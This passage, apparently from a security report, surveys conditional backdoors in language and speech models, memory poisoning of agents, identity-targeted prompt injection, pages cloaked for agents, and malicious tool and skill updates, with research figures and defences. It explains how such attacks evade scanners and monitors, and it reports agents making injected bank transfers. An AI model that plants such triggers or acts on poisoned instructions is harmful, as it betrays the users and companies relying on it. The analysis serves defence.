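With only thirteen clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%. One of them came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop such weaknesses by accident, when they learn a false shortcut from their training data. Attackers can exploit these "natural trojans" too. A working trigger is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but it doesn't prove that someone planted the trigger.

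A hub would also have to decide what counts as a change in behaviour. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers used a different final test and weighted the score differently for each of the two payloads. Neither test would detect a supplier payment to the wrong account, so someone would have to write a test for tool calls that the user didn't ask for. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, such as the hidden marks some developers use to identify their own models.

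### Dates, meanings and lengths

The insecure-code test shows that the scanner can find a date when it is a fixed string in the user's message. The published version would probably miss SilentCall's date, which was in the system prompt, because the scanner's near-empty prompt starts the leak at the user's turn and its clean-up step deletes system prompts. Both the prompt and the clean-up step are easy to change.

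SilentCall's harmless training examples also contained dates, so many dates would recur in the leaked text and the right year would have to stand out by its score. That score would probably be weak, because an agent that does its normal work and adds one upload changes its output much less than a model that repeats an insult. A condition such as "31 March or later" could be even harder to find. If the attacker used a different date in each poisoned example, each date might recur too rarely to become a candidate.

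A trigger that consists of a meaning is even harder for the scanner to find. Headlines about future events share a theme but hardly any wording, so a search for recurring fragments would find little. A person might still notice the theme in the leaked examples, so it is worth spending an hour reading them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial matches, so the scanner could no longer benefit from them.

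In Lazarus, the attacker adjusts only a few neurons, so the model probably has no memorised poisoned examples to leak.

Some triggers contain no words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made models respond to the length of their input, using a minimum length, a range or an exact length as the condition. Under some of these conditions, an ordinary conversation can set off a malicious tool call by growing long enough. A scanner would find nothing suspicious in any fragment of that conversation. A tester can meet such a condition by running some very long sessions.

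### One person's voice as the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), a study from Imperial College London, the trigger is one person's voice, so the target only has to talk to set off the attack. In many voice assistants, a speech model turns sound into a transcript and an agent acts on the transcript. The transcript doesn't record who was speaking, but the speech model processes the sound itself and can respond to the voice. The attacker needs control of the model's fine-tuning and some recordings of the target. The researchers used 2 minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program.

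The study is the closest evidence that an attacker can tie a trigger to a named individual. The table gives results for Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech model, attacked with a payload that replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Target | Attack success rate | False activation rate on other speakers |
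|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 0.0% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 0.8% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 0.0% |

The runs varied so much that an attacker with one attempt could do far better or worse than the average. Similar voices caused more false activations, and 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers most similar to Watts set off the attack. Limiting Dench's recordings to the frequency range of a telephone line cut the success rate to 53%. A subtler payload, which added or removed a "not" in what the target said, worked in 35% of the clips where it could apply.

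In the test with agents, the speech model added a request to transfer 5,000 dollars to the end of its transcripts of the target's speech. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of Dench's clips, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 96.9%). The altered transcripts then went to four agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases, GPT-4o in 57%, Claude Sonnet in 71% and Claude Opus in 82%. Multiplied by the 93.2%, these rates imply that roughly 45–77% of Dench's clips would have led to a transfer. The request reached the agents as the user's own words, so a defence that treats only retrieved text as untrusted would not have stopped it.

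Fine-tuning on ordinary, clean recordings almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. In the models poisoned to target Patel and Watts, the attack's success rate fell from 55% and 66% to at most 2.3%, even when the recordings did not include the target's voice. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes in sound and produces text or tool calls directly, kept much more of the backdoor. One clean dataset lowered its average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. Another worked for Patel but left a 30% success rate for Watts until the researchers added recordings of her voice. Two targets are too few to explain this difference.

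Disguising the speaker's voice before it reaches the model also helped at first, but the attack's success rates recovered to between 53% and 99% when the researchers added disguised recordings to the poisoned training data.

A buyer might also notice that the model performs worse. Whisper-medium's word error rate on one benchmark rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Krčo and colleagues compare the altered model only with the original, so fine-tuning in general may account for some of the increase. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends testing a speech model against its original version and retraining it on clean audio. For a voice agent that can move money, it also recommends confirming payments through another channel.

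### Inspecting weights and activations without a reference

Zeng and colleagues also tried to find Lazarus edits without the original weights. Edited neurons tend to have unusually large weights and to push strongly towards one token, and the researchers combined five measurements of such traits into a detector. They used 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 clean ones, keeping some of each for testing. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

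Those rates would overwhelm a model hub. Suppose it scans 10,000 checkpoints, of which 10 contain an edit. The detector would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 970 false alarms among the other 9,990. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really contains an edit would be

$$\frac{0.914\times 10}{0.914\times 10+0.097\times 9990}\approx 0.9\%$$

The test included only 31 clean checkpoints, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, which would mean 200 to 2,600 false alarms.

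AI agents did better on this measure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each and no hint about the attack. Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1 of the 103 clean ones, but it declined to give a verdict on the other 102. Opus identified 56% of the edited checkpoints, wrongly flagged two clean ones, and judged 47 edited ones clean.

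A hub could run the detector that needs little compute on every checkpoint and send only the flagged ones to Astra. If the two made independent mistakes, about 7 edited and 9 clean checkpoints would remain for people to examine. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since both examine the same weights.

The edited checkpoints in the detector's training and test sets all came from three base models and one method of attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. TrojAI's experience supports his caution. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, and became much less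 effective on large, complex ones. Methods that worked for images also often failed for language.

A checker can also run the model and inspect its activations, the numbers its neurons produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers used these numbers to distinguish a sleeper agent's malicious behaviour from its normal behaviour. Using this method before deployment requires prompts that trigger the backdoor, and a buyer rarely has those.

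The voice study found a trace of the attack in the model's internal activity, but it needs further testing. The study's main method trains the speech model to tell speakers apart, then attaches the payload to one of them. Afterwards, the target's identity accounted for 72% of the variance along the strongest direction in that activity. An auditor could look for this pattern, but an attacker can avoid it by skipping the speaker training. Without that training, the figure fell below 1% and the fixed-phrase attack still worked about as often, although it misfired more and the model made more transcription errors.

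### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount.

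One way to backdoor any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can query the model but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

A stronger result covers a checker who has the weights and the training data. Here the firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Write *h* for an honestly trained model, *h̃* for the backdoored one, and *D* for any efficient test that outputs 1 when it declares a model backdoored. Then

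$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|\approx 0$$

so the test does practically no better than guessing. The proof relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For one type of model these concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, they concern finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

The stronger result covers two simple kinds of classifier and does not extend to language models. It also concerns triggers that the attacker makes with a secret key at the time of the attack. If the trigger is instead a date, a department or a voice, the victim sets it off without the attacker's help, and a tester who thinks of it can do the same. In the finance example, a tester could set off the trigger by setting the clock to the afternoon of 31 March and using the agent as a finance clerk, however well the weights hide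 the rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The client can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm followed the agreed method, which requires much more computing from the firm. The client can also add noise to the inputs, but only if it knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to them are. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little extra training.

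For backdoors planted through poisoned examples, a newer result favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a condition *V* that enters training only through the labels of the examples. If those examples can teach the condition to the model, they can also teach it to a defender who runs the same training. The defender's reconstruction *V̂* then satisfies

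$$\Pr[\hat V(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

where *ε*₀ is the backdoor's false activation rate and *ε*₁ is the share of triggered cases in which it fails. A reliable backdoor of this kind is therefore one that a defender can reconstruct accurately. In experiments on four language models, attack success and reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy to learn. When it was cryptographically hard, the attacker and the defender both did no better than chance.

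The theorem assumes the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply the triggered examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to find by choosing a rare trigger. A company facing the finance attack might have none until the afternoon of 31 March.

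## Conditions planted in what the agent reads and remembers

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights can still plant a condition in text that the agent will read. The weights may be sound, so checking them won't reveal the attack. For example, the planted text might give one instruction for finance staff and another for everyone else. To follow it, the model needs only the user's identity, which the harness often supplies.

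### One email, three readers

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. Copilot's context included the user's name, job title and manager. Rehberger sent three people, himself included, one email containing a biography of Albert Einstein and a separate instruction for each recipient, identified by name.

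*Who Am I?*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows what each reader saw after asking Copilot about the email. Rehberger saw a greeting from "Copirate", the second reader saw a message denying access, and the third saw a summary of the biography that named the University of Washington instead of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology.

The third result is the most worrying because it looks like an ordinary summary. If that reader had asked a colleague to check the email with Copilot, the colleague would have seen a different result. Rehberger left the instructions visible, but notes that an attacker could hide them with a tiny or pale font. Each reader's result comes from a single demonstration, so the post shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often it works.

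Microsoft told Rehberger at the time that the problem didn't need immediate attention. It has since described several defences (Microsoft, 2026): filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and a settings page where users can view and delete what Copilot remembers. Microsoft also says that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur, but it publishes no success rates, so it's hard to tell how much more difficult the attack has become.

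A more direct response is to withhold the user's identity and the date from the model that processes untrusted text. That model reads the email and passes a few fixed fields, such as the invoice number and amount, to a second model that has access to the identity and date. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) recommends a similar split for web agents, though mainly to keep hidden instructions away from the planning model.

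The attacker can still put a wrong account number in one of the fields. But that number would be wrong for every reader on every date, so a tester would have a fair chance of noticing it.

The split makes the agent less useful. A model that isn't given the date can't work out when "next Friday" is, and one that isn't told who the user is can't pick out that person's tasks from an email to a whole team. The split can also leak, because the email's address line may contain the name that the harness withheld. If one of the fields is a free-text summary, the planted condition can pass through it to the second model, which has the information needed to apply it.

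### From an email in January to a payment in March

For an email sent in January to cause a payment on 31 March, its text has to get through four stages:

1. **Writing.** The agent reads the email and saves a note that a supplier's bank details will change at the end of the quarter.
2. **Storage.** The note survives while the memory system merges, rewrites and deletes entries.
3. **Retrieval.** On 31 March a clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the memory system finds the note because it concerns the same supplier.
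4. **Action.** The model reads the note and the date together and uses the new account number.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three of these stages. Their attacker controls a document that the user shares with the assistant, but can't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{attack})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

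The table gives the rates for attacks meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related topic:

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude rarely wrote the false memory, but acted on it in 60% of cases once it was stored. Most of its resistance was therefore at the writing stage. That resistance persisted when a separate memory manager did the writing. The manager stored 5.5% of the false memories in Claude's sessions, compared with 46.5–82.5% in the other models' sessions.

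When the later request was on an unrelated topic, the memory system retrieved the note only 13–18% of the time, and the models acted on a retrieved note 6–17% of the time. The researchers estimate that the attack succeeded end to end in 3–66% of related cases and 0–5% of unrelated ones. These estimates are not simply the product of the table's columns.

Retrieval therefore works as a condition itself. A note about paying a supplier will mostly reach people who pay that supplier, so the attacker can target finance staff without mentioning them. The rates are about topics, though, and don't measure how reliably a model follows a note with a start date in it.

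The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that real products are vulnerable, but it overstates the average risk because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked.

Some companies already use the technique for advertising. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, most of them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts were instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, in some cases only for a subject such as finance. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory.

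### What happens to a note in storage

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through five open-source memory systems, in runs of up to 60 sessions. When the payload was simple, four systems stored some form of it in about 98% of runs or more. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract short facts from each session, stored it in 61% of runs.

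A stored payload wasn't always retrieved. A-MEM, a system that searches its notes on past sessions, retrieved the payload in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti retrieved it in 33%. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the database held the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts, which didn't include that text. Someone who audits only the database would judge the two systems about equally exposed.

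After the researchers tuned the payload to each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46% with Letta, with the others in between. In longer runs that mixed different kinds of work, the effect faded over time in four systems but stayed at around 15% in Letta, probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory in the context of every session.

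An agent that acts on a poisoned note may also save a record of what it did, and that record then contains the attacker's instruction too. With the tuned payload in A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least some of it from these later entries. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established rule.

### A harmful session with nothing suspicious in it

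On 31 March the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice are genuine, and the payment tool works properly. A filter on incoming text finds nothing, because the attacker's text arrived ten weeks earlier. The note looks like one a competent assistant would write. Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned memories work best when they resemble a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model can follow them and still appear to do what the user asked.

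Reading the retrieved memories may not help either. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a flight, where one memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while an ordinary-looking one redirects the payment. A content check flags the harmless one. A more reliable method is to neutralise each memory in turn, replay the session and see whether the harmful action changes.

This check takes one replay per memory. If the agent retrieves ten memories for each task, the check takes about ten times as much computation as the task, so a company would probably use it only for payments and other risky actions. The replays must also run on a copy of the payment system, or they will send real money.

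Testing memories one at a time can miss the harm if the attacker spreads it across several. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack built from tasks and experiences that are each harmless when judged separately. Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that filters applied when a memory is written let through records that become harmful when the agent retrieves them together or meets a trigger.

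A study in *IEEE Access* used 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory to examine how such attacks develop over time. One of the researchers describes the study in an article carried by Stuff. The attacks fell into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor triggering and slow drift in particular could get past checks that judged each step separately, until their effects appeared in later interactions.

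Backdoors and slow drift probably escape detection for different reasons. A backdoored agent behaves normally until its trigger appears. With slow drift, each step is slightly wrong, but not enough to raise an alarm. Suppose an agent remembers a limit above which payments need a manager's approval, and an attacker gets it to raise the limit by 26% on ten occasions, making it about ten times as high. Comparing each value with the previous one would show only modest changes, but comparing the current limit with the original would reveal the problem at once.

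The study also found that some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded. A tester who stopped when the agent seemed to have recovered would pass an agent that was still poisoned.

The researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. This takes longer than testing single prompts, and the sequence still has to include whatever triggers the attack. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), points out that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice.

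The harmful session may leave a trace in the order of the agent's tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that send data out by email, using agents that look up destinations in their memory. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a stored fact before it sent the email. A monitor can watch for that sequence without evaluating any text. But this works only if recalling a memory is a visible tool call, and many harnesses instead add memories to the context before the session starts. An agent that often looks up a colleague's address before emailing them could also trigger false alarms.

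### How much a full memory protects

The best-known figures for memory poisoning come from MINJA, an attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker picks a victim, such as a hospital patient with a certain ID number, and asks the agent questions about that patient, adding a false reason to look under a different ID.

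The agent saves its answers, including the faulty reasoning, as examples for later use. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the false reason each time, and the saved examples lead the agent to keep reasoning the same way. The final record pairs an ordinary question with faulty reasoning. When a doctor later asks about the patient, the agent retrieves that record and may copy the mistake.

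Across three kinds of agent, MINJA got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attack also has the narrowest kind of user condition, because it affects only questions that mention one person's ID.

These rates depend heavily on what else is in the memory. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical-records agent (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026). It succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient. The rate fell because the agent retrieves only the three most similar records, and most of those were legitimate. When the researchers let it retrieve ten, the success rate rose to 38%.

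The experiments used one pair of patients and small, old models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other agents, though the direction of the effect probably will. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with around 50 harmless sessions before the attack, and found that the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. *SMSR* (2026) states the same effect as a formal guarantee.

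Still, a company shouldn't rely on a full memory as its defence. An attacker who wants one large payment needs the attack to work only once, and with a system called Memora it worked at least once in 45% of the runs with a full memory. Legitimate memories also protect only the subjects they cover, and an agent will have few of them about a new supplier or a job that comes up once a year.

An attacker might try to outnumber the agent's legitimate memories with malicious ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, had to store the same payload hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

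*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with other routes into an agent. It tested seven known attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, drive a simulated car or use websites. Against GPT models, attacks through memory succeeded in 78% of triggered cases on average, compared with 60% for attacks through tools and 44% for attacks on the agent's planning. Memory was the most effective route in four of the five model families, while tools were slightly ahead in DeepSeek.

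Those averages leave out the website tasks, where memory attacks worked 87–97% of the time against Gemini but no more than 9% of the time against the other three models tested. All three memory attacks assume inside access to the system, which someone sending an email doesn't have, so the study is better evidence of what poisoned memory can do than of how easily an outsider can poison it.

As with backdoors in weights, these attacks were hard to detect from ordinary performance. A memory attack on one coding agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded in 88% of triggered cases, yet the agent's accuracy on the same tasks was 76% with the attack and 78% without it.

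### Labels, confirmation and expiry

A defender can try to stop the agent from writing the false note. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside content in markers and told the model not to form memories from anything inside them. For attacks on an assistant's general behaviour, this cut the share of false memories that GPT-5.5 wrote from 99.8% to 4.6%, and the share that Gemini wrote from 88.6% to zero. But GPT-5.4 still wrote 70% of the false memories, and DeepSeek wrote 79%.

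Carefully optimised instructions, without markers, did better and brought every model's rate down to about 6% or less. But when the attacker adapted to the new instructions, Kimi's rate went back up to 65%. The drawback of either approach is that the agent stops learning from documents on its own. A clerk who wants it to remember the delivery terms in a contract has to ask it to.

Another approach is to let the agent write the note but record where it came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour raises the score, as does the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar contact or vendor. In the finance example, the harness could let the agent use an unconfirmed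 note from an outside email to draft a reply but not to make a payment.

The labels are hard to keep accurate. Memory systems constantly merge and rewrite entries, and the records an agent saves after acting on a poisoned note would look like its own experience. To prevent this, each new entry must inherit the labels of everything used to create it. But agents read outside text in almost every task, so most of the memory would soon carry the untrusted label, and a strict rule would block much of the agent's useful work.

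Letting a model decide how far to trust a memory is also risky. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence in which a model helps assign each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave all 82 a perfect score, although 54 of those were poisoned. A label recording where a memory came from doesn't depend on how convincing the text is.

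Users can confirm a memory once, when the agent saves it, which interrupts them less often than approving every action. This can still lead to approval fatigue. The clerk may also have no way to judge the note, since the supplier might really be changing banks, and the only good check is to call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email. With a shared memory, the harness must also choose whom to ask, because in an attack like MINJA, the user whose session produced the memory is the attacker.

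Expiry limits how far ahead an attacker can plan. If the harness deletes notes after 30 days, a note planted in January is gone by 31 March. But expiry also deletes legitimate notes that the agent still needs, such as those about a supplier the company pays once a quarter. It also misses copies. If the agent copied an instruction from January into a new record last week, that record is only a week old and won't be deleted yet. Clearing a poisoned memory after an incident therefore requires finding the copies too.

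Gradually lowering trust in entries as they age is less drastic than deleting them, but it had no effect in the January study. All 82 accepted entries had started with a perfect score, so none dropped below the threshold in a simulation.

These drawbacks are hard to avoid altogether. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

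### Pages that only agents see

A website can send different pages to different visitors. Fraudsters have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show harmless pages to search engines and security scanners. Zychlinski describes how an attacker can use it against agents.

When a request arrives, the server checks for signs that the visitor is an agent. Browser automation software often leaves recognisable traces, some companies publish how to identify their agents, and many agents connect from data centres rather than homes or offices. If the signs are strong enough, the server sends a page with malicious instructions. Other visitors get the normal page, so a person who opens the link to see what the agent read will find nothing wrong.

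Zychlinski tested this with an internal website that offered documentation for programmers. The version served to the agent first requested authentication with a private key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the attack can work, but a test of one page and three models from 2025 can't establish how often it would work today or how many such pages exist. Zychlinski leaves counting the pages to future large-scale crawling.

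Results from 2026 suggest that models differ widely in their vulnerability to a related attack. Pulipaka and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on web agents that hid instructions in a page's code, placing them in a fake user review instead. The adapted attack planted false memories about the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour in 0–4% of cases with GPT and Claude models, but in 62–79% with Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek.

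Cloaking works well for attacks limited to certain users or times because the server decides what to send for each request. It can send the malicious page only to one company's network on one afternoon, then return to sending everyone the normal page. An investigator who visits later will see a clean page, even when using an agent. The best evidence is then the copy of the page that the targeted agent originally received, if the harness saved and kept it.

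The natural check is to fetch the page under several identities, such as the agent and an ordinary browser on a home connection, and compare the results. This at least doubles the number of requests and slows the agent down. Legitimate pages also differ between visitors because of adverts, prices and language, so a person or program has to decide which differences matter. The requests should go out at about the same time because pages change, but two simultaneous requests for an obscure page could reveal the check to whoever runs the server. The check is also harder for pages behind a login, where the company may have only one account.

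Alternatively, the agent can disguise itself as an ordinary visitor so that it receives the same page as everyone else. It can then no longer identify itself openly, and it may break the rules of sites that want to know when a visitor is an agent.

Removing hidden text from pages is easier and worth doing, but it would not have stopped the attack on Cursor if the request for the key was ordinary visible text. Only the agent saw that page, so the attacker did not need to hide anything.

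Security companies could also send out decoy agents that carry worthless keys and raise an alarm when a page requests one, as Zychlinski suggests. A decoy will catch pages that target agents in general, but it would catch a page aimed at one company on 31 March only if it were on that company's network that day.

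## Conditions in tools, updates and hosted services

A website can show agents a different page from the one everyone else sees. Similarly, the companies that supply an agent's tools, software updates and hosted model can send different things to different users, and so can anyone who breaks into their systems. Such an attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights or the agent's memory, and the condition that triggers it may never reach the user's computer.

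An attacker who wants to redirect the supplier payment on 31 March has several ways to do it:

- The payment tool passes the company's review in January, and its vendor ships a malicious version in March. Security engineers call this a rug pull.
- The update server recognises the company's account and sends it a special version, while other customers get the ordinary one.
- The tool runs on the vendor's own server, which treats requests from certain accounts or regions differently that afternoon.
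- The service that hosts the model changes its standing instructions or swaps in another model at noon, then restores the original at 6 p.m.

An engineer found the Fannie Mae logic bomb by reading the code. This method works only if the harmful code already exists and the reviewer has a copy. The vendor may not have written the harmful code yet when the customer reviews the tool, and the customer never receives code that runs on the vendor's server.

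### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean versions

Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. One of these, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Koi, the security company that exposed it, says an independent developer copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

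That version came out on 17 September 2025 (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*). Koi published its report eight days later (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*).

Koi, which sells protection against packages like this one, estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% of them were in active use. But ThaiCERT puts total downloads at little more than 1,643, and some of those were presumably of the clean versions, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

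The added line contained no date. The attack began for each user when they installed version 1.0.16, so anyone who stayed on 1.0.15 was unaffected. A tester in August could have read every line of code and set the clock to any date without finding the attack, because the malicious line had not yet been added.

The attack had no fixed end either. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept forwarding email. Those copies also preserved the evidence. If the tool had run on the developer's own server, the developer could have removed the line that forwarded email for everyone at once and left customers with nothing to examine.

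### Grok's prompt on 14 May 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had got around the existing review. It adds that xAI had blamed another unauthorised change in February, when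 Grok briefly censored certain sources.

Users of postmark-mcp were each exposed when they installed an update, but Grok's users didn't have to install anything. A change to a hosted prompt can take effect for everyone at a moment the attacker chooses and end just as abruptly. Anyone testing Grok the day before the change, or after xAI had restored the prompt, would have found a normal chatbot.

People noticed the change because Grok's replies on X are public and these were conspicuous. An agent that altered one account number in the private sessions of 50 finance staff would attract much less attention.

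Publishing the prompts makes ordinary changes easier to scrutinise, but readers can't check that the server is using the published text. Someone who can bypass the review may be able to bypass publication too. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the change of 14 May also caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. Outsiders would need a trustworthy record of which prompt was in use at each moment to settle a question like that.

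### Skills and tool servers in 2026

Agents can also load skills, which are text files of instructions for a particular task. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reported an analysis in which Noma Security considered skills fairly resistant to rug pulls. A skill is usually a static file that somebody has to update by hand, whereas an MCP server set to "latest" fetches any new version each time the agent loads it.

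A static file can link to content that changes. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. After the skill passed every check, the firm swapped the content behind a link in it, without having to change the skill file. Hoppe cautions that the firm sells security products and that parts of its account are self-reported.

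Criminals used a similar delay that summer on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They cloned real skills under misspelt names and left them harmless while the install counts grew. Later they added instructions to steal passwords and cloud credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs, though The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that the figure counts downloads, not individual victims.

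The skills were trending on 11 July and again on 1 August, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Defenders had spotted two other uploads by the same attacker within two hours. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them, but users still had to delete the copies on their own machines, as with postmark-mcp.

A registry can catch many malicious skills by scanning them, but only if they are already malicious when scanned. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users, and later 824 as the marketplace grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. The skills.sh clones would have passed a single scan made while they were harmless.

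Attackers who have remote access to victims' machines may not need to write a condition into the code, because they can look at each victim first and decide by hand whom to attack and when. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, November 2026) describes an extension that collected information about the user's machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that gives the attacker this kind of access.

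### Hashes, signatures and renewed approval

The simplest protection against a changed tool is to record the cryptographic hash of the version the company reviewed and have the harness block any version with a different hash. A hash function turns a file into a short string, which changes if even one character of the file changes. With a modern function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

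Fixing the version number is weaker, because the packages a tool depends on can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case from the laboratory of Corelight, a security company. An administrator's workstation was set to run one exact release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, it ran that release with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of the server's 69 packages changed, including its cryptography library. The project had a lock file listing the hash of every package, but the program that launched the server ignored it.

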